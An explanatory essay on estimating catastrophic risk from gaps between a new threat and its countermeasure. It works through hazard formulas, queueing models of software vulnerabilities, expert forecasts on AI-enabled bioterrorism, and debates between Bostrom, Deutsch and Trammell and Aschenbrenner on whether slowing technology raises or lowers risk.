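Suppose a threat has a hazard of h a year while nobody can counter it, and the gap lasts G years. By the time the gap closes, the threat has added h × G to the cumulative hazard. Some hazard remains afterwards, because the countermeasure doesn't always work and doesn't reach everyone. If it reaches a share c of the people or systems at risk, and removes a share e of the danger where it is in use, the hazard falls to h × (1 − c × e). Over a period of T years,

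H = h × G + h × (1 − c × e) × (T − G)

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and the gap lasts two years, after which a countermeasure that is 95 percent effective reaches 90 percent of those at risk. The countermeasure removes 85.5 percent of the hazard and leaves 0.145 percent a year. Over 20 years, the gap contributes 0.020 to H and the remaining 18 years contribute 0.026, so the probability of catastrophe is about 4.5 percent. More than half of the hazard comes after the gap has closed. Raising coverage to 99 percent would cut the probability to 3.0 percent, while halving the gap would cut it only to 3.7 percent.

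Multiplying c by e assumes that protection grows in proportion to coverage, which is not quite true of either vaccines or patches.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* provides real forecasts for the same calculation. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

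On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, so c × e is about 89 percent and 0.10 points a year remain. If the safeguards arrived three years after the capability, the gap would add 2.85 points of cumulative hazard, more than the 1.7 points added over the following 17 years.

### Many threats

A technology that produces one threat will probably produce others, so the assessor needs to know how many are open at a time. Little's law, a theorem from the mathematics of queues, gives the answer. The average number open, L, is the rate at which threats arrive, λ, times the mean time each one stays open, W:

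L = λ × W

If two new threats arrive each year and each stays open for 18 months, three threats are open at any time, because three arrive in every 18 months. Little's law extends this calculation to averages when threats arrive irregularly and stay open for different lengths of time, regardless of the order in which defenders deal with them. The law requires that the number of open threats not grow without limit.

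If each open threat has a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the three together have 0.6 percent. Over 20 years that gives H = 0.12, or a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. Each threat adds only 0.3 percent during its gap, but 40 of them arrive in 20 years.

In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) compared the law with records from public trackers where software projects list their open problems. The number of open items correlated with λ × W at 0.73 to 0.83 across projects and periods. Many of these items were ordinary bugs, so the comparison tests the arithmetic but provides little evidence about catastrophes.

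The 11 percent leaves out the threats that defenders have already countered. Suppose each of those keeps a twentieth of its original hazard, or 0.01 percent a year. Defenders counter two more threats every year, so after 30 years there are 60, and together they are as dangerous as the three open ones. Over the first 20 years, countered threats add 0.04 to H, which raises the probability from 11 to 15 percent. An assessor can leave a countered threat out of the calculation only if it has disappeared, for instance because nobody runs the vulnerable program any more.

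### Why long gaps dominate

In practice nobody knows in advance how long a gap will last. Suppose a countermeasure will take 1 year with probability 0.9 and 20 years with probability 0.1, and the hazard is 1 percent a year. The probability of catastrophe before the gap closes is

0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.009 + 0.018 = 0.027

or about 2.7 percent. An assessor who used only the median gap, which is 1 year, would get 1.0 percent. Two-thirds of the danger comes from the one case in ten where the countermeasure is slow, because that case is nine times less likely but lasts twenty times as long. The median would still be 1 year if the slow case took 200 years.

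Using the mean gap of 2.9 years is much more accurate here and gives 2.9 percent. This is slightly too high because a catastrophe can happen only once, however long the gap. The error grows with the hazard. At 20 percent a year, the mean gap gives 44 percent, but the correct figure is 26 percent.

W in Little's law has to be the mean, which can be far from the median in real records. Among 1,672 resolved issues from Apache software projects, Stucke found a mean resolution time 10.7 times the median. Using the median in λ × W would therefore give about a tenth of the true backlog. Even that mean is too low, because it leaves out the 328 issues in the sample of 2,000 that were still unresolved.

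Security flaws show a similar pattern. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that patching times were *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long delays are not rare. Simple queue models use an exponential curve, which badly underestimated how many flaws stayed open for a long time.

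All of this assumes the hazard stays constant during the gap. If it grows, long gaps matter even more. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws that attract more attackers the longer they stay open. Suppose the number of attackers on an open flaw doubles every month, while the share of flaws still open halves every two months. After two months, half as many flaws are open but each has four times as many attackers, so total attack activity has doubled, and it keeps doubling every two months.

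In that situation the average number of attacks per flaw is infinite, even though each flaw suffers a finite number, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time. Cosandal and colleagues showed that the average stays finite only if defenders both find flaws and clear the queue of patches faster than the number of attackers grows, so being fast at one doesn't make up for being slow at the other. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and their number can't keep growing. Which version is more accurate depends on the threat. A probability of catastrophe, unlike the average number of attacks, can't exceed 1, but the assessor should still check whether the hazard in year ten of a gap is the same as in year one.

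### Where the hazard figures come from

A count of past incidents can be used to estimate the risk of ordinary software break-ins, but not of the worst catastrophes, because, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, those have never happened.

A record with no catastrophes rules out very high hazards. If the hazard had been 6 percent a year for the last 50 years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been 5 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 61 percent, so the record is only weak evidence for a hazard of 0.01 percent over one of 1 percent. For threats that could kill everyone, even this evidence is suspect, because nobody would be alive to record a failure. The record also provides little evidence about a threat that has only just become possible.

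The alternative is to model the risk. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviews 67 published estimates and the methods behind them. Some researchers extrapolate from small disasters to large ones, assuming that sizes follow a regular curve. Others break the catastrophe into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. For a pandemic that starts with risky influenza research, the steps are that a laboratory worker gets infected and that the infection then escapes the laboratory's safeguards. Two teams used this simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

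More elaborate models break the problem down further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total. The experts' ranges at least show which input they disagree about. But many of the inputs are still expert opinions, and the result is hard to check because there is little data on harm that AI has caused.

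Such a model can produce the kind of annual probability that a gap calculation needs. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack.

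#### What forecasters say

The third source is direct estimates of the total. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08, 1 and 2 percent if it is slow. The 5 percent by 2050 corresponds to a hazard of roughly 0.2 percent a year.

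The risk estimate depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, or about 4 percent a year.

Using the 0.2 percent as h in the gap formula would be a mistake because that figure already accounts for whatever defences the forecasters expected. Some of them thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Multiplying such a figure by the length of the gap counts the defences twice and makes the answer too low. The survey on biological weapons avoids this problem because its respondents estimated the risk both with and without safeguards.

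Forecasters also disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9 percent and of extinction at 1 percent. Experts on the individual threats gave considerably higher figures, and few people on either side changed their minds after discussion.

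The forecasters' accuracy so far does not settle whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Among individuals, accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

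The experts on biological weapons made a similar mistake about timing. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median expert had said this capability would raise the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, so by the experts' own estimates, the higher risk began years earlier than most had expected.

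New evidence can bring forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who learned the results of a randomised trial on whether AI helps people do laboratory work, and saw each other's estimates. The range of their estimates of outbreak risk narrowed notably, and most estimates fell slightly. This is encouraging, but people who see each other's estimates may converge without getting closer to the truth.

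With this much uncertainty, a single figure for the residual exposure is misleading. In the example with three open threats, a hazard of 0.2 percent each gave a residual exposure of 11 percent over 20 years. A hazard ten times lower gives 1.2 percent, and one ten times higher gives 70 percent. An assessor should publish that range with the reasons for preferring one end of it.

### Threats that share a cause, and attackers who choose

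Adding up hazards treats the threats as separate, but they may not be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated.

A shared cause can lower the chance that any threat strikes while raising the chance that all of them strike together. Suppose three threats each have a 0.2 percent chance of striking in a given year. The chance that at least one strikes is about 0.6 percent if they are independent, but 0.2 percent if a single event triggers all three. The chance that all three strike in the same year rises from 8 in a billion to 0.2 percent, which is 250,000 times higher. A shared cause therefore matters most when society could survive any one of the threats but not all of them together.

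Failures can also spread from one system to the next. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a break-in that spreads through a computer network if it reaches new machines faster than defenders can isolate the infected ones. Unpatched flaws make each machine easier to infect, so a large enough backlog can turn a small break-in into a large one. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI finds flaws eight times faster than before. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling the capacity to fix flaws reduced the damage more than weakening the links between systems did, and doing both worked best. The model's parameters are assumed, but the results show why the hazard of one open threat can depend on how many others are open.

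Attackers cause a different problem because they can choose when and where to strike. Suppose a defence is down for 18 months in every ten years. An accident at a random time has a 15 percent chance of happening while the defence is down. An attacker who can wait will always strike then, so a hazard estimate based on accidents would be nearly seven times too low.

Countering one threat may also reduce the total risk by less than the sum implies. Countering one of three open threats should lower the total from 0.6 to 0.4 percent a year, but it stays at 0.6 if the same attackers switch to the other two. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that formulas of this kind, which the United States used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists, can direct resources to the wrong places. The hazard of a deliberate attack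 depends partly on the attacker's other options, so the assessor has to estimate it again whenever those options change.

### When threats arrive faster than defenders can handle them

The example with three open threats used a fixed 18-month gap. But defenders can work on only a few threats at once while the others wait, so the gap depends on how many threats arrive.

Suppose one team of defenders works on one threat at a time and can counter eight every three years, or about 2.67 a year. Threats arrive at random, and the time needed to counter each one also varies at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean gap between a threat's arrival and its countermeasure is 1 divided by the difference between the team's capacity and the arrival rate.

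| New threats a year | Mean gap | Open on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 months | 0.6 |
| 2 | 18 months | 3 |
| 2.5 | 6 years | 15 |
| 2.6 | 15 years | 39 |
| 2.67 or more | no limit | no limit |

With two threats a year, the team spends an average of four and a half months working on each, and the other 13 and a half months of the gap are spent waiting. With 2.5 a year, the number of open threats is five times as high, although only a quarter more threats arrive. These are long-run averages, and a queue close to capacity can take many decades to reach them.

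The number of threats awaiting a countermeasure also grows without limit when, on average, new threats arrive exactly as fast as the team can handle them. In a quiet year the team runs out of work, and it can't save the unused time for a busy year.

When threats arrive faster than countermeasures can be developed, Little's law can't be used because the backlog never settles to an average. If four threats arrive each year, the backlog grows by 1.33 a year. It starts at 3 and reaches about 30 after 20 years, when a new threat would have to wait about 11 years for its countermeasure. At 0.2 percent a year for each open threat, the probability of catastrophe over those 20 years is 48 percent. An assessor who doubled the arrival rate but kept the 18-month gap between threat and countermeasure would get 21 percent.

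Overload is common in software. Stucke estimated that 94 percent of new issues in the Apache sample, and nearly all in the Mozilla sample, entered queues where work was arriving at least as fast as people finished it. The growing backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects fits this pattern.

AI that speeds up defenders may not solve this if it also speeds up attackers and the appearance of new flaws. Yun and colleagues modelled what happens when all three become four times as fast. Successful attacks rose fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, because there were four times as many flaws and attackers were as likely as before to reach each one first. The average number of open flaws stayed the same, because each stayed open for a quarter of the time. When only the attackers' side sped up, successful attacks rose to 13.23.

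Defenders who can't keep up can still deal with the worst threats first. Stucke replayed the records with the same capacity but put the most severe issues at the front of the queue. Critical issues then spent 227 fewer days open in Apache and 59 fewer in Mozilla, while less urgent issues waited longer and the total backlog didn't shrink. That may be acceptable for a catastrophic risk assessment if the few threats that could cause a catastrophe are at the front. The assessor should then calculate the gap for those threats separately instead of using the average for the whole queue.

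This depends on defenders recognising the dangerous threats early, which overload makes harder. Faghani models this by having sorting get worse as reports outnumber the people who assess them, so that serious flaws get stuck behind trivial ones. In the Apache records, the priority people gave an issue predicted whether it would be fixed quickly about as well as a coin toss.

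## What happens if some threats cannot be countered

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that a countermeasure would eventually arrive. An assessor can test how much the result depends on this assumption by assigning some probability that it is false and recalculating.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Let q be the probability that a threat has no countermeasure. With probability 1 − q, the danger ends when the gap closes after G years. With probability q, it lasts for all T years of the assessment. If the hazard is h a year while the threat is open, and a countermeasure works perfectly once it is in wide use, the probability of catastrophe is

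(1 − q)(1 − e^(−hG)) + q(1 − e^(−hT))

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year, the gap is two years and the assessment covers 50 years. If a countermeasure is certain to arrive, the risk is 1.98 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that none exists, the risk is 3.85 percent. That small chance nearly doubles the risk because a threat that stays open for 50 years has a 39 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, about 20 times the chance for one that closes after two.

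| Chance that no countermeasure exists | Risk with a 2-year gap | Risk with a 10-year gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.98% | 9.52% |
| 1% | 2.35% | 9.81% |
| 5% | 3.85% | 11.01% |
| 20% | 9.45% | 15.48% |

Doubt about whether every threat can be countered matters most when the gap is short, which is when the assessment otherwise looks most reassuring. Faster development can't remove the risk from threats that have no countermeasure. If q is 5 percent, the risk would be 1.97 percent even if every possible countermeasure arrived instantly.

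The problem gets worse if the technology keeps producing threats. In the earlier example, two threats arrived each year, each stayed open for 18 months, and each open threat had a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. If one in twenty has no countermeasure, a permanent threat arrives every ten years on average, and the number of open threats grows without limit. On average, the permanent threats add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard in the first 10 years, 0.04 in the first 20 and 0.25 in the first 50. After about 57 years, they have added more than all the temporary threats combined.

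An assessor can't read q directly from historical records. The dates for HIV, for example, would look the same whether a vaccine arrives next year or never. But the assessor can work out which value of q would change the conclusion. With the two-year gap, threats without a countermeasure account for half the risk once q reaches about 4.8 percent. Anyone less than 95 percent sure that a countermeasure exists should therefore worry more about whether one exists than about the exact length of the gap.

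### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black ball through luck rather than special care.

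Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly change how the world is governed. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no world body can reliably stop states from harming each other. Among billions of people, a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

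Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous capability. It closes when people can afford a technology that limits the damage, or when they lose the ability to cause it. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, which is the case q represents. Bostrom suggests nuclear weapons may be an example.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group will cause it. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could confiscate all of those materials or keep the method secret for long.
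- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful states gain both the means to devastate civilisation and a strong reason to use it. If either side in the Cold War could have wiped out the other's weapons by attacking first, fear alone might have started the war.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** Huge numbers of people each benefit from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating. Burning fossil fuels would have been like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
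- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden risk and devastates civilisation by accident. The example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter, which physicists consider extraordinarily unlikely.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause harm does little against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. For example, the number needed might be anything from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers about 0.3 factors of ten out of five, or 6 percent of the possibilities.

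### Surveillance as a countermeasure

Bostrom considers secrecy, deterrence and controls on materials, and finds that each helps only with some vulnerabilities. A general solution would need policing that could stop almost every individual attempt at mass destruction, as well as global governance strong enough to restrain states.

He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Every country would have to take part if a single attacker could kill billions.

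This system would take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days of warning. Bostrom gives the example of a laboratory that publishes a result and a blogger who then explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments would therefore have to build the system in advance, and could perhaps keep it on standby. But a government could switch it on for other reasons, such as suppressing its opponents. Bostrom discusses safeguards, including a rule that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system. He thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to build such capacities, but doesn't say whether it outweighs the reasons against.

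Surveillance that prevents attacks is a countermeasure in the broad sense, so counting it makes q smaller. But it carries its own hazard, much as Joy said of the nanotechnology shield. Suppose surveillance ends a threat with a hazard of 1 percent a year after two years, then creates a 0.3 percent chance each year of a permanent tyranny as bad as the catastrophe it prevents. Over 50 years,

H = 2 × 0.01 + 48 × 0.003 = 0.164

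With surveillance as the countermeasure, the chance of disaster from either the original threat or tyranny is about 15 percent. That is much lower than the 39 percent with no countermeasure, but much higher than the 2 percent an assessor would get by treating the threat as solved. If the chance of tyranny were above 1 percent a year, the surveillance would be more dangerous than the threat.

### When attacking is easier than defending

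The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. If attacking is far easier, a countermeasure may be physically possible but too expensive to rely on, or it may let too many attacks through.

Missile defence is a well-known example. In the 1980s the United States started the Strategic Defense Initiative to make nuclear arsenals obsolete by intercepting incoming missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, says the programme spent heavily but could not produce an impenetrable defence.

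A missile shield would have to be nearly perfect to stop every warhead in a large attack. Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 warheads and the shield has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. About 50 would get through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, the shield would need about a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each one. The 95 percent shield may therefore be a poor countermeasure to an all-out attack, but it could still be very useful against a single missile launched by mistake.

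The superpowers relied on deterrence instead. By the mid-1960s each could retaliate even after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. A near-perfect missile defence might have made deterrence less stable, because a country that no longer feared retaliation could attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues count a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back as a possible "superweapon".

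They also argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen takes a long time, during which the pathogen spreads, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems can go years or decades without a software patch because some can't stop running, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and some use programs whose developers have gone out of business. An attacker has to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. An attack could burn out large electrical transformers within minutes, and replacing them can take years.

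Much of this evidence shows that defences are slow or incomplete, not that they are impossible. A virus with no cure may still have a vaccine, and a patch may already exist for an unpatched power station. These cases support a larger G or lower coverage more than a larger q. The difference may not matter over a limited period, since a countermeasure that takes 60 years is no help in a 50-year assessment. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. These organisms would be made from mirror-image molecules and might evade immune defences altogether, so they are a better reason to worry about q.

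*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more broadly that if dangerous AI capabilities spread widely, a strategy that relies on defence has to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Deterrence won't make up for missing defences, because some attackers are willing to die. If there are five kinds of weapon and an independent 90 percent chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of an adequate defence against all five is only 59 percent.

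That calculation assumes the five chances are independent, which they may not be. Barnett and Scher also favour halting advanced AI development. They mostly state their pessimism about biological defence without showing that it is impossible. They accept that better defences could prevent some disasters and that controlling the supply of dangerous materials could help.

### Countermeasures that stop working

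A countermeasure can work for years and then fail because attackers adapt. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a period during the Cold War, the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Nuclear strategists had trusted submarines because they thought an enemy couldn't find them all, so the Soviet deterrent may have been much weaker than people assumed. Someone could likewise design a pathogen to resist existing treatments.

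Suppose each countermeasure takes two years to put in place and then works for eight before attackers get round it. Over 50 years, the threat has no working countermeasure for ten. At a hazard of 1 percent a year during those ten years, the risk is 9.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent if the first countermeasure had lasted. Every version of the threat has a countermeasure, so q is zero, but treating the first countermeasure as permanent understates the risk by a factor of almost five.

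### Threats that nobody foresaw

An assessor can't estimate a gap for a threat that isn't on the list. Even experts who look for dangers can miss one. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute, but the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

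Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had done a much more important calculation, to check whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The scientists calculated a risk below that, and they were right. But as Bostrom points out, it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not this one. A calculated risk of three in a million means little if there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error.

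If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody could have developed a countermeasure afterwards. The whole risk of a disaster like this comes at first use, so the assessor should add it as a single probability instead of a yearly hazard. Only countermeasures taken beforehand can help, such as rechecking the calculations or not running the test.

### Deutsch's argument that problems are soluble

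The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic about countermeasures. In a TEDGlobal talk, Deutsch (2005) argued that if the laws of physics allow something, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from doing it. His example was a cube of intergalactic space the size of the solar system, which looks empty but contains about a million tons of matter. That is enough to build a space station where scientists could keep making discoveries, if they knew how to get started. He concluded that problems are inevitable but soluble. If he is right, q is zero for every threat that physics allows people to counter.

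He also argued that no precaution can prevent a problem nobody has foreseen. People therefore need a general ability to fix problems, which they get by creating knowledge. The earlier coronavirus research that sped up the COVID-19 vaccine supports this, because the scientists couldn't know which virus would cause a pandemic. If somebody had stopped their work because it had no immediate use, the vaccine would probably have taken longer.

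In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel about the dangers of technology, Deutsch responded to Bostrom's urn by arguing that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge helps people deal with other dangers. For example, a large asteroid would once have wiped out humanity, but he thinks that today it would only mean higher taxes. He admitted that the next ball could still be black.

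Patel also raised the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that destroying things is much easier than building them. Deutsch answered that civilisation has become steadily safer, and that he doubts anyone could end it today even on purpose, because there would be survivors. But a disaster with many survivors could still kill 15 percent of the population, which is Bostrom's threshold, so Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than it seems. The growing ability to deal with asteroids is also weak evidence about weapons that nobody has invented yet.

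### Why a soluble problem may not be solved in time

Deutsch's principle puts no limit on how long a solution will take. He accepts this, saying in the 2005 talk that survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". If a countermeasure takes 60 years and the hazard is 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years is 39 percent, the same as if the problem were insoluble. Even if every problem is soluble, the probability that no countermeasure comes into wide use within the period of the assessment can be high. An assessor who accepts Deutsch's argument should therefore define q as this probability.

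More intelligence doesn't remove the delay either. Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed, in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that knowledge can't grow instantly, however fast a computer thinks, because somebody has to run the experiments. Researchers running a clinical trial, for instance, have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Deutsch also said that nuclear weapons in the right hands had bought "decades of leeway" in which to deal with hostile states, so even on his view gaining time can be important.

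Deutsch's principle is only that a solution is possible. Physics may allow both the attack and the defence, and people may learn how to attack first. Some solutions may also cost too much or require a degree of control that people refuse to accept.

Deutsch would object to using q at all. He told Walker that probabilities for events like the end of civilisation describe what is in somebody's head and reveal nothing about the world. Pinker was more sympathetic to such numbers because they impose some discipline, though he agreed that under extreme ignorance people may just be picking them at random. That is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement. But leaving q out of the formula sets it to zero, and an assessor needs a reason for that choice too.

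Deutsch's warning about unforeseen threats also applies to a halt, because stopping a line of research may prevent people from gaining knowledge they would later need against a threat nobody expected. An assessor who counts only the dangers a halt removes will overrate it. However, slowing one kind of work need not slow other kinds. Deutsch told Patel that deciding which knowledge to create first is a scheduling problem, and that it would be reasonable in principle to make laboratories safer before doing dangerous experiments in them.

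## Whether a delay shrinks the exposure or prolongs it

Suppose a threat becomes usable in year 10, its countermeasure comes into wide use in year 14, and the hazard between those dates is 1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.04, so the probability of catastrophe is 3.9 percent. A government that slows research to lower this probability could cut it to a quarter, leave it unchanged or nearly double it, depending on which research it slows.

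| What the government does | Threat usable | Countermeasure in wide use | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 3.9% |
| Halves the speed of all research | Year 20 | Year 28 | 7.7% |
| Delays only the threat, by 3 years | Year 13 | Year 14 | 1.0% |
| Delays the threat by 3 years, but defenders can't start until it exists | Year 13 | Year 17 | 3.9% |
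| Delays the threat by 3 years and the defenders by 5 | Year 13 | Year 19 | 5.8% |

In the earlier formula, the exposure gap is N + D − T. Delaying the threat raises T, which shrinks the gap only if N + D rises by less. If defenders can't start until the threat exists, as when a patch has to wait for the program to be written, N rises as much as T, and the gap starts later but stays the same length. Freitas feared that a broad ban on nanotechnology would lead to the case in the last row, because defenders would obey the ban and attackers would partly evade it.

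The table is based on a hazard that stays at 1 percent a year however fast research goes. This assumption makes sense for a weapon that somebody might use at any time, because more years mean more chances to use it, but much less sense for an experiment that could go wrong only on the day somebody runs it.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom (2014) distinguished *state risk*, which grows with the time spent at a given level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from each advance in technology, however long the advance takes. Nuclear arsenals carry state risk, since every year of a standoff is another chance for war. The feared ignition of the atmosphere by the 1945 nuclear test was a transition risk, since waiting a year to run the same test would not have made it safer.

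*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how to pace AI. In the model, slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

Suppose a technology passes through ten levels, with a constant state hazard of 0.2 percent a year and a 0.5 percent hazard from each step up. At one year per level, the cumulative hazard is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, and the probability of catastrophe is 6.8 percent. At two years per level, the state hazard's contribution doubles and the probability rises to 8.6 percent, so on these assumptions any slowdown raises the risk.

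### Adding up the hazard level by level

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this into a general argument against slowing technology down. Their simplest model contains only state risk. The hazard δ depends only on the overall level of technology, A. Because A includes protective technologies such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones, the hazard can rise or fall as A increases.

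The usual way to find the cumulative hazard is to add up the hazard over time. But if technology only ever advances, it passes through each level once, and the hazard can be added up over levels instead. The time spent at a level is 1 divided by the speed of progress there, written Ȧ, so

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there. Doubling the speed at every level halves that time, which halves each contribution and therefore H.

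Suppose technology passes through five levels with hazards of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year, after which the danger is negligible. If each level lasts ten years, H is 0.22 and the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent. If each lasts five, H is 0.11 and the probability is 10 percent.

People living through the faster version might not believe that it was safer, because they would reach the most dangerous level in year 10 instead of year 20. Over the first 20 years, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent on the faster path and only 6 percent on the slower one. The two cumulative probabilities become equal in year 25, and after that the faster path's is lower. An assessment covering 20 years would therefore favour slowing down, while one covering 50 would favour speeding up, even if both assumed the same hazards. In a January 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, Trammell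 and Aschenbrenner accepted that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

#### What stagnation does in the model

If technology stops for good at any level, the hazard stays above zero forever, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in disaster.

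However, if the world in the five-level example stopped permanently at the first level, where the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, it would take 220 years to accumulate as much hazard as the slower path does in total. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised the objection that if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than climbing the "risk mountain".

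In the model, a temporary halt adds exposure equal to the hazard at the current level multiplied by the length of the halt, and it brings no benefit. Ten years at the first level would raise the probability of catastrophe from 20 to about 21 percent, while ten years at the third level would raise it to 27 percent. On these assumptions, a halt adds the most risk when the danger is greatest, which is also when people are most likely to demand one.

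The model leaves out natural disasters, which Hughes counted as a reason to keep developing technology. The omission makes little difference, because the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, according to an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

### When safety improves with the calendar

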